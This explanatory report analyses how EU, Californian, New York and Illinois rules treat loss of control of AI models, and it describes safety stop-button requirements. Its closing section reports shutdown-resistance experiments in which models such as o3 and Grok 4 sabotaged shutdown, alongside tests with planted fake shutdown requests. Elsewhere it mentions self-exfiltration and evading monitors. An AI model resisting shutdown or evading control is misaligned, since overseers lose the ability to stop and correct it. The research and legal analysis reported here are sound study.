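**Responsibility inside the company (Commitment 8).** The laboratory has to decide who oversees systemic risk, who manages it, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. A large company is presumed to have done so if it follows a model arrangement, in which the executive who monitors risk management must not also run research or product development. This would stop the head of research from also checking whether a research model is getting out of control. The European Commission's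 *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) offered a legal interpretation of the commitment and a checklist, on the grounds that this division of responsibilities needed the most clarification.

### After release

The laboratory must keep monitoring the model once customers are using it, for example by analysing logs, collecting reports from users or checking reasoning that the model does not show to the public. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable released version, its written reasoning where available, and a version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's rules, and it can normally delay their publications by no more than 30 business days.

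The laboratory must update the Model Report if new evidence materially undermines the case for accepting the risk. Such evidence could arise when a customer gives the model new tools, or when researchers find that the model can recognise a test the laboratory relied on. For its most capable models, the laboratory must also send an update at least every six months, with exceptions, for instance if the model has not changed or a more capable one is due in less than a month. It must review the framework at least once a year. Commitment 9 covers serious incidents, including self-exfiltration, and sets reporting deadlines that depend on the harm.

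Under Commitment 10, signatories keep technical records for at least ten years after a model's release. They publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and can remove sensitive commercial information. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, criticised this limit because it reduces outside scrutiny of safety practices.

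### Companies set their own thresholds

The Code requires the laboratory to set measurable tiers but does not specify where they should be. One laboratory might treat a model as dangerous when it can do a week of AI research unaided, and another only when it can do six months' worth. Both could comply if they justified their choices. The laboratory also chooses the size of the safety margin, the format of its risk estimate and, within limits, its outside evaluators.

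The obvious criticism is that companies assess their own models against tiers they defined themselves. A laboratory that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model has a strong commercial reason to find that it falls below the tier that would delay its release. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, adds that the AI Office has to enforce the rules using definitions that are hard to compare and that it has little power over. Her examples include what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when a company may stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without prescribing them.

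Her claim that companies need not disclose these choices as decisions is a little too strong for signatories. They must justify their tiers to the AI Office and record the key decisions in their risk management, and the AI Office can ask to see those records. But the Code does not require a common format, so comparing two laboratories' answers would still be difficult.

CSET sees some protection in having companies set their tiers in advance, because they cannot simply relax their standards when a profitable model is ready. This protection is incomplete, since the Code also lets companies update their frameworks. In the example, the laboratory could raise its self-copying threshold from 10% to 20% in April and release the model in June. It would have to record how and why it made the change, show that the framework was still state of the art and send the new version to the AI Office within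 five business days. These requirements would let the regulator see a change made for convenience, but would not rule it out.

The strongest argument for letting companies set their own thresholds is that nobody yet knows where the thresholds should be. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) accepts this approach for now, because methods for managing AI risk are still young, but argues that later rules should set explicit limits. It cites aviation, where the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Aviation authorities can draw on decades of flights and accident investigations, but no comparable record exists for loss of control, and a fixed number written in 2025 could be measuring the wrong thing by 2027. The Code avoids this problem by referring to the "state of the art", which requires companies to adopt better methods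 as they appear.

This defence works well for the thresholds, but it does less to explain why each company should also choose its own units. Regulators could ask every laboratory to report results on a few common tests of self-copying or autonomous research without deciding what score is too dangerous. Companies can at least start from a shared template, the example framework published by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, though METR warns that it may not fully comply with the Code. The European Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years, so the first review would be due by July 2027.

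### From "loss of human oversight" back to "loss of control"

The experts published three drafts before the final text, and the name of the risk changed twice. The first draft described loss of control as an inability to control powerful autonomous general-purpose AI, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. That draft listed automated AI research as a separate risk, according to Mondaq's *European AI Office Publishes First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* merged the two risks as "loss of human oversight".

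| Version | Date | Name of the risk | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | Loss of control | Automated AI research is a separate risk |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | Loss of human oversight | Now includes automated AI research |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | Loss of control | Large-scale discrimination leaves the list of mandatory risks |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | Loss of control | Definition based on directing, modifying and shutting down a model |

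The second draft's name for the risk could easily have caused confusion, because Article 14 uses "human oversight" for the recruiter's supervision of a ranking tool. A company might have thought that assigning a supervisor dealt with the risk. The final definition is also easier to test than the first two, because a laboratory can check whether its staff can still retrain or stop a model. "Inability to control" mostly repeats the term it is supposed to explain.

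The drafters also became more careful in how they described capabilities. The first draft referred to "dangerous" capabilities and propensities, including self-replication and misalignment, according to RPC's *EU publishes draft Code for general-purpose AI models*. The second draft dropped "dangerous" and explained that capabilities are not risks in themselves, since many also make models useful.

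The second draft required companies to assess five risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft removed it from the mandatory list, and the final text includes non-discrimination only among the examples that companies draw on when looking for further risks. Discrimination is the harm that matters most to the applicants in Lyon, and their protection now depends more on the rules for the ranking tool, which have not yet started to apply.

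Hugging Face, which hosts a large platform for openly shared models, made some of the sharpest criticisms of the loss-of-control category in its commentary *EU AI Act* (2025). The commentary called the risk, as defined in the third draft, "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than a plausible hazard. It also argued that without a scientific consensus, no developer could prove that it had taken proper care. Large companies could produce loosely related results, it said, but small and open developers could not afford to. Hugging Face wanted the risk moved to the optional list at least until the next review.

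The drafters kept loss of control on the mandatory list. Under the second draft's criteria, major international frameworks had to recognise a risk, providers had to be able to assess it or reasonably be able to develop methods for doing so, and existing work had to show that some aspects could be assessed. Loss of control could meet those criteria without anyone showing that a catastrophe was likely. Recital 110 also made it difficult to leave out. Hugging Face's point about small developers has more force, because the staff, testing and documentation the Code expects are expensive. To address this, the Code allows smaller companies to simplify some of the work, for example by giving less detail in their Model Reports.

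Other companies objected more generally to the burden. An unsigned submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, called parts of the draft overly complex, inflexible and beyond what the Act required. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 16 commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final chapter has ten. AI Frontiers reported that 46 chief executives asked for a two-year pause in the obligations for general-purpose models shortly before the Code's publication.

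The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, defended rules that apply to the models themselves. Its director, Gaia Marcus, compared general-purpose models to car engines and argued that it makes sense to set safety standards for an engine used in thousands of products. AI Frontiers called for the rules to go further and criticised how they treat models that companies use only internally, where it considered loss of control a significant danger.

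### Who signed, and what binds the others

A September 2026 copy of the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, a decision reported in Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). It must show compliance with the transparency and copyright rules in other ways.

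The list does not show how many companies follow the loss-of-control procedure. Many signatories are small, and the safety chapter is relevant only to companies with the most advanced models. The drafters assumed that 5 to 15 providers would come under the systemic-risk rules. In July 2026, just before enforcement began, OpenAI outlined how its safety, security and transparency work matched the Code (Daws, 2026: *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

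Meta refused to sign the Code, and Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

A company that refuses to sign the Code must still meet the four duties in Article 55. Without the Code or a harmonised standard to rely on, it must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the European Commission assesses. The Commission expects the company to report its measures and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. The company may also face more requests for information and access to its models. A signatory can withdraw at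 any time, but it would then be in the same position.

A signatory has to accept loss of control as a systemic risk and set capability tiers for it. A non-signatory such as Meta could instead argue that its model poses no such risk, or that another method assesses it better. When the Code came out, Meta's own safety framework left out loss of control, according to AI Frontiers. If it still did, Meta would have to persuade the Commission that Article 55 allows the omission, even though recital 110 lists problems of control among the risks that need attention.

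## Loss of control in California's SB 53 and later US rules

Suppose the San Francisco laboratory uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train its new model and had revenue of $3 billion last year. It is then a large frontier developer under California's SB 53 and has to follow that law as well as the EU rules.

California's legislators named loss of control in the opening findings of SB 53, alongside AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, but did not define it. Most of the bill's duties for AI laboratories depend on another term, "catastrophic risk", which covers only some ways of losing control of a model.

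### The definition of catastrophic risk, clause by clause

In AGORA's copy of the statute, the definition begins with a "foreseeable and material risk". In ordinary legal usage, a risk is foreseeable if a competent developer could anticipate it, and material if it is serious enough to affect a decision. SB 53 defines neither word and sets no probability threshold, so a developer that estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster has to judge for itself whether that risk is material.

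The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. This wording covers a model that escapes before any customer has used it, either during training or from the server where the developer keeps the weights.

The developer's activity must also "materially contribute" to the harm, though it need not be the only or main cause. If a model cuts the power to a hospital and a faulty generator makes the harm worse, the model has still contributed. New York's original frontier bill was narrower. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it required the developer's conduct to be a "substantial factor" in the harm and the harm to be a "probable consequence" of that conduct.

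The harm must involve more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property losses. Property can be intangible, so destroyed data may count. Violations of fundamental rights do not count, although they can contribute to a systemic risk under the EU's definition.

All the harm must arise from "a single incident". Suppose a model commits 200 frauds of $10 million each. The total is $2 billion, but if each fraud is a separate incident, none comes close to the threshold. A court might treat them as one incident if a single escaped model carried out the whole campaign, but SB 53 does not settle this. The definition is also a poor fit for gradual loss of control. A company might hand over more and more decisions to models that its staff can no longer correct, and the resulting harm might not arise from any single incident.

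Finally, the incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

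The harm threshold applies to all three. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary lists the threshold as a separate alternative, which would make every evasion of control, however harmless, a catastrophic risk. The statute's wording does not support that reading.

SB 53 also excludes some risks. A model's output doesn't count if people could find substantially similar information in a source other than a foundation model, such as a chemistry textbook. The bill also exempts lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A separate section excludes losses in the value of equity. If news of an escaped model cut the laboratory's market value by $5 billion but the model damaged nothing, the loss would not count towards the $1 billion. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's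 *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill shortly before it passed, lists these exemptions among the changes legislators made to address opponents' concerns.

### Unsupervised conduct and evaded control

The clause on unsupervised conduct covers cyberattacks and the listed crimes if no one was supervising the model. The clause on evasion depends instead on what the model did to the people who were supposed to control it.

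A model can act without supervision while doing exactly what its user asked. Suppose a criminal tells a model to break into 300 company networks and leaves it running unattended. The clause on unsupervised conduct can apply to the attack. It is less clear whether the model has also evaded its developer's control, because the developer presumably prohibited hacking, but it was the criminal who got around the prohibition.

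A model can also evade control while someone is watching. Suppose an engineer monitors every action of a model that runs a chemical plant, and the model disables her stop command. The model has evaded her control, even though she was supervising it and it may have committed none of the listed crimes.

Both clauses contain words that SB 53 does not define. It is unclear whether oversight is "meaningful" if a supervisor approves thousands of actions an hour without reading them, and SB 53 has no equivalent of Colorado's rule against defaulting to the system's output. The meaning of "evading" is also unclear. If a broken network connection stops a shutdown command from reaching the model, people have lost control of it, but the model has arguably evaded nothing. The EU Code's definition would cover this case more easily, because it depends only on whether people can still reliably shut the model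 down.

The words "or user" extend the clause on evasion to the control that a business has over the AI it uses. In ordinary language, the supermarket chain in Lyon is a user of the laboratory's model, and so is a factory owner in Ohio. If the model evades the factory owner's attempt to stop it, the clause can apply even if the laboratory could still shut the model down. But SB 53 does not require the factory owner to supervise the model or check that the stop command works. The laboratory has to consider how its model might escape the control of customers it may know very little about.

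### Three invented events

These three examples show how the conditions work together.

| Event | Did the model do something on the list? | Is the harm large enough? | Does it meet the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model copies its weights to a rented server, and engineers delete the copy two days later | Yes, it evaded its developer's control | No, nobody suffered any harm | No |
| A model blocks a factory owner's stop command and wrecks $2 billion of machinery | Yes, it evaded its user's control | Yes | Yes |
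| A model installs an update the owner authorised, and a fault in the update wrecks $2 billion of machinery | No | Yes | No |

The definition covers risks, so the harmless escape does not itself meet it. But it could be good evidence of a foreseeable risk that the next escape will do damage. The laboratory would then have to deal with that risk as its own safety plan provides. The EU Code is more direct, since it treats a model's self-exfiltration as a serious incident.

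The blocked stop command meets every condition, as long as the damage counts as one incident. A fall in the factory owner's share price would not count towards the threshold, so if it made up $1.2 billion of the $2 billion loss, the remaining $800 million would be too little.

In the third example, the agent stayed within its permissions. It may have worked overnight with nobody watching, but a faulty update that the owner authorised is neither a cyberattack nor a listed crime. SB 53 largely does not cover a model that follows instructions but makes a very expensive mistake, though the owner may be able to sue over the wrecked machinery under contract or product liability law. The result under SB 53 would change if the owner had told the agent to attack a competitor's factories and left it unsupervised.

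The second and third events could be hard to tell apart. Investigators would need logs showing whether the model blocked a stop command or never received one, and the developer and its customer would probably hold those logs.

### What a large frontier developer must do

The laboratory must write, implement, comply with and publish a "frontier AI framework", its plan for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the laboratory approaches ten subjects, several of which matter directly for loss of control: the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, its review of those safeguards before release, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased weights. It must also cover risks from the laboratory's own use of its models.

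The laboratory must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Under the EU Code, the AI Office receives an unredacted framework, while the public may get only a summary. California requires the laboratory to publish the framework rather than a summary, but no state official has to approve it.

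The laboratory must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must include basic information, such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can apparently report that no outside evaluators took part, because SB 53 does not require their involvement. The law also does not require random samples of test results, which the EU Code's Model Report must include.

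The law also prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The prohibition does not require a developer to disclose every worrying test result, but the developer could not publicly claim that its model had never evaded monitoring if its staff knew otherwise and the claim was material.

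The protection for whistleblowers matters because outsiders can't easily see whether the laboratory follows its plan. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, the events a frontier developer must report to the state. The laboratory may not retaliate against such an employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the information shows such a danger or violation.

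A large developer must also give these employees an internal channel for anonymous reports, with monthly updates on any investigation. If an employee shows in court that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The special protections do not cover contractors, whom legislators removed from the bill, or employees with no safety role. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations.

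The whistleblower rules cover more models because their definition of catastrophic risk refers to a frontier developer's foundation models, including those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A safety researcher at the developer could therefore be protected for warning about a smaller model that the framework does not have to cover.

A large frontier developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalty applies to missing or inadequate documents, prohibited false statements, unreported incidents and failure to follow the framework. Only the attorney general can bring the case. SB 53's penalty section does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must publish basic transparency reports and report incidents.

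For the laboratory, $1 million is about 0.03% of its $3 billion annual revenue. The supermarket chain, a smaller company, could in time face an EU fine of up to €60 million for breaching its duties as a deployer. An earlier version of SB 53 had a maximum penalty of $10 million.

### A plan to follow, without a safety standard

SB 53 requires a developer to follow its own plan but does not require the plan to be good. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the bill required developers to disclose "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks, but set no particular standards for the disclosures.

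Suppose the laboratory promises in its framework not to release any model that succeeds in 10% or more of its attempts to copy its weights out of a simulated server. If it then releases a model that succeeds in 12%, it commits a violation. A competitor whose framework sets the limit at 50% can release a model that succeeds in 40% without breaching that framework, although this model is much better at escaping. Under the EU Code, the competitor would at least have to justify its limit to the AI Office and decide that the remaining risk was acceptable.

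This gives companies a reason to promise less. The attorney general can easily test a precise commitment on self-copying, whereas a promise to "consider evidence of reduced controllability" is very hard to breach. Companies can also weaken a precise commitment. Read literally, SB 53 would let a company raise the limit in its framework on 1 May, release a model under the new limit on 15 May and publish the new framework with a justification by 31 May.

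In July 2025, Meta's published framework did not cover loss of control. Omitting the topic entirely would be risky for a large developer under SB 53, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes evading control, and the framework must specifically address models that circumvent oversight during the company's own use. But the law lets each company decide how much detail to include. Two developers could probably both comply even if one set numerical limits for self-copying and for disabling monitors and the other wrote two paragraphs about judging each model case by case.

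The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation doubted that the state would discover many broken promises. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The state also receives incident reports and summaries of some risk assessments, but the developers write those documents. Legislators originally planned independent audits from 2030 but removed them.

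According to SB 53's findings, the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but not consistently enough to protect the public. Before the law, a company could quietly abandon its framework, whereas a large developer that does so now can face a penalty. Large developers must also publish their reasons when they change their frameworks.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a stricter kind of rule. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have set a safety standard, though a vague one. It would have prohibited releasing frontier models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", the Future of Privacy Forum reported. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after agreeing changes with legislators. She objected that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity",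 according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), drops the prohibition and replaces the original rules with ones closely based on California's. Its definition of catastrophic risk is the same in substance as California's, including the clause on evading the control of a developer or user, so the three invented events would have the same results in New York.

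The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law and the first to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
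| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | No | Yes, every two years | Yes, every year, from 1 January 2027 |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

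New York's law adds the words "in detail", which should make it harder for developers to comply by writing only two vague paragraphs. The state is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers will have to file a statement with it identifying themselves, their main owners and their contacts before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The office can make rules and consider further reporting requirements, so New York could ask for more information about loss of control without passing another statute. By contrast, California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. However, the amended New York act has no special protection for whistleblowers.

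Illinois goes furthest in checking what companies publish. It requires an audit by someone with relevant technical expertise and no financial interest in the company, although the company pays the fee. The auditor will see unredacted documents, assess the company's internal controls and report whether it has substantially complied. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

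In the 10% limit example, an Illinois auditor could find the 12% test result and report that the laboratory had broken its own rule by releasing the model. This answers part of the criticism that California depends on leaks and suspicion. But the audit checks compliance with the Illinois requirements, which do not include a maximum success rate for self-copying, so the competitor with the 50% limit could still pass.

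A company that operates in all three states can probably use one framework if the framework is detailed enough to meet New York's requirements. The states define the risk in the same way, but their filing, reporting and audit rules fit Levi and colleagues' description of state laws as an emerging "patchwork".

### Federal pre-emption and the White House accord

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law that would pre-empt the three state statutes.

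President Donald Trump has also tried to limit state regulation through an executive order of 11 December 2025. It told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot itself repeal a state statute, so the agencies need a basis in existing federal law for their challenges, and courts can reject their arguments.

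In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft AI bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A Senate draft followed in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a proposed duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models, and provisions to override state AI laws. Such a bill would override California's rules, but it would let the federal government keep a dangerous model off the market, which SB 53 does not allow California to do.

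All three states already allow a developer to follow an equivalent federal standard in place of state rules, once the state has designated one. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that in California and New York this covers only incident reporting. In Illinois it can cover the whole act, but the federal standard must also match the state's requirements on risk assessment and independent audits.

For now, the federal approach to frontier safety is mostly voluntary. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the administration reportedly finalised a voluntary framework for developers of the most capable models in August 2026 but did not publish it. The government can still act forcefully under other laws. The think tank also reports that in June the government applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, forcing the company to withdraw them from public access.

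On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) reported that the accord had four layers of controls and audits and left open the possibility of later legislation. "Morally binding" means that courts cannot enforce the commitments. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Vice President JD Vance presented the accord as a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’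 executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

The accord does not replace state law. If a large frontier developer falsely announced that an auditor had approved its safeguards against loss of control, the White House could do little under the voluntary accord, but California's attorney general could sue because SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

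The November 2026 elections may change the federal position. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state rules to survive the Democrats' gains but thinks those gains could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

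## The stop-button requirement and models that resist interruption

Under California's SB 53, a model that blocks a factory owner's stop command can pose a catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't require anyone to give the owner such a command. The EU's AI Act does require one for high-risk systems. Under Article 14(4)(e), as reproduced by the European Commission, the Munich firm must enable the recruiter in Lyon to intervene in the ranking tool's operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that allows the tool "to come to a halt in a safe state".

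A ranking tool is easy to stop. If the recruiter notices, a third of the way through 600 applications, that the tool is misreading French diplomas, the recruiter can press stop and the tool scores nobody else. If the tool also sends rejection emails, stopping in a "safe state" would mean holding back the unsent ones and showing which applicants had already received theirs. The Act does not define the term, so the firm has to work out what it means for its own product.

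### When an abrupt halt does harm

Some systems are dangerous to switch off. Perez (2026) gives the example of a chemical plant in *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law has dealt with stopping machines. The plant's running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material under control, so cutting the power can set off a runaway reaction or release toxic gas. Trained operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order.

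High-risk AI can raise the same problem, because Annex III covers safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. Suppose an AI system controls pumps and valves to keep the pressure in a town's water mains within safe limits. If the stop button cuts all the pumps at once, the sudden change in pressure could burst a main. To halt safely, the system might need to slow the pumps over several minutes and then hand control to an engineer. The person who pressed the button would need to know that the system was supposed to keep acting during those minutes.

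Machinery standards distinguish a stop that removes power immediately from one that brings the machine to a controlled stop before removing power. Under ISO 13850, as Perez describes it, an emergency stop takes a single human action and "shall override all other functions", so it has to work whatever the normal controls are doing. Chemical plants have an automatic shutdown layer with its own sensors, logic and valves. In a common design, a loss of power or signal moves the process towards its safe state, so a fault in the shutdown layer tends to stop the plant.

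Article 14 does not require the button to be independent of the system it stops, so on the wording alone, a button that only sends the model a message asking it to stop might qualify. Recital 73 is not binding, but it supports a stricter reading. It calls for oversight measures that guarantee, where appropriate, "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 73*).

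Even a separate stop mechanism needs protection. In 2017, investigators found malware designed to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. According to Perez, they discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An AI agent with permission to change the software around it could similarly tamper with its own stop button.

### What a stop button depends on

A stop button helps only if someone presses it in time. In February 2026, a man became trapped in an escalator at a station near Boston, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button beside them. He died ten days later. The riders could see that hazard, whereas the recruiter would have to infer a fault from a list of scores. Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 recorded incidents of AI harm. Nobody stopped the system in 972 of them, although a stop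 was available in 340 of those. The database collects failures, so these figures don't show how often people stop AI systems successfully, but they do suggest that people may not use a stop button even when they have one.

The stop button also has to halt everything that is running. The recruiter's button can stop the supermarket chain's use of the tool while the laboratory's model goes on answering other customers. That is fine for a ranking tool but less satisfactory for an agent, a system that carries out tasks by using other software. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an agent, including the model, the program that runs it, their separate servers and the power supply. Different companies usually control these places. Stopping the model does not cancel instructions it has already issued, and shutting down one server does not prevent the program from starting again on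 another. None of the forty laws, standards and company policies in his survey provides for halting an agent at several of these places at once.

Finally, the system must not act to prevent the halt. Unlike a lathe, an AI agent might do so, because it cannot finish its task once it is off. Avoiding shutdown is therefore useful for almost any goal. Theorists have made this argument since at least 2008, and researchers have more recently tested it on widely used models.

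### The 2025 experiments and the dispute over them

The best-known tests come from Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. They gave a model a series of maths problems and told it partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger its shutdown. In the first trials, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, according to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026). When the researchers explicitly told o3 to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100 runs. Claude and Gemini models almost always complied.

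The full study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, appeared in September 2025 and covered thirteen models in more than 100,000 trials. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it answered further questions after it should have shut down. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to comply.

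Wording made a large difference. An instruction in the user's message to allow shutdown cut the rate of shutdown resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding that the model should allow shutdown even if doing so interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67%. Its rate fell to 2% only when the message said this instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

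Models were also more likely to resist when the researchers put the instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company writes for its product and users normally don't see. This probably explains why stricter wording raised Grok 4's rate of resistance from 93% to 97%, as Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported. The effect of placement is awkward for the Munich firm, because the system prompt is the obvious place to tell a model to obey the stop button.

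In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models arrive at their outputs, offered a simpler explanation. It argued that the models had received conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. The team built a similar test and ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure.

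| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes precedence over the task | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown only after the task is finished | 100% |

In the last three versions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. Gemini's written reasoning supported the team's explanation. In a third of the non-compliant runs without an advance instruction, that reasoning included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. The team saw a risk of accidents from unclear instructions and little evidence of a survival drive, but it did not claim that its wording would work in other settings.

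According to Live Science, the Palisade researchers had named unclear instructions and survival behaviour as possible explanations, but thought that these "can't be the whole explanation". Their clearer instructions had reduced resistance without ending it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own test and found it less effective than the wording DeepMind had written. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, and both show that small changes in wording can have a large effect.

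In the comments under the Google DeepMind post, one critic argued that a model that avoids shutdown to finish a task is already reasoning in the way safety researchers worry about, even if a firm instruction can still override it. A member of the team replied that a goal taken from a prompt is much easier to control than one a model carries between settings. Thorstad is also cautious about drawing large conclusions from the Palisade study because it used a single task, involved no serious harm and found persistent resistance mainly in Grok 4.

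This dispute is mostly about why models resist interruption, which matters a great deal for predicting what more capable models will do but much less for Article 14. If the recruiter presses stop and the system carries on, the recruiter has lost the ability to interrupt it, whether the cause was a survival drive or the kind of ambiguous instructions that businesses often write.

### Tests and incidents in 2026

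Newer tests use more realistic work. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a shutdown request partway through recordings of AI agents doing programming and other computer tasks, then observed how a model responded. In the October study, they tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 tasks or sessions, for 63,000 tests in total. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from their authorised operator.

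Most models nearly always stopped. Across all seven models, the non-compliance rate was 0.8% on one set of software tasks, 3.6% on the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% on recorded sessions with human developers. The researchers also ran a smaller test without the signature check, and another with fake shutdown requests planted in files that the agent read. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

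| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no signature check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol (OpenAI) | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
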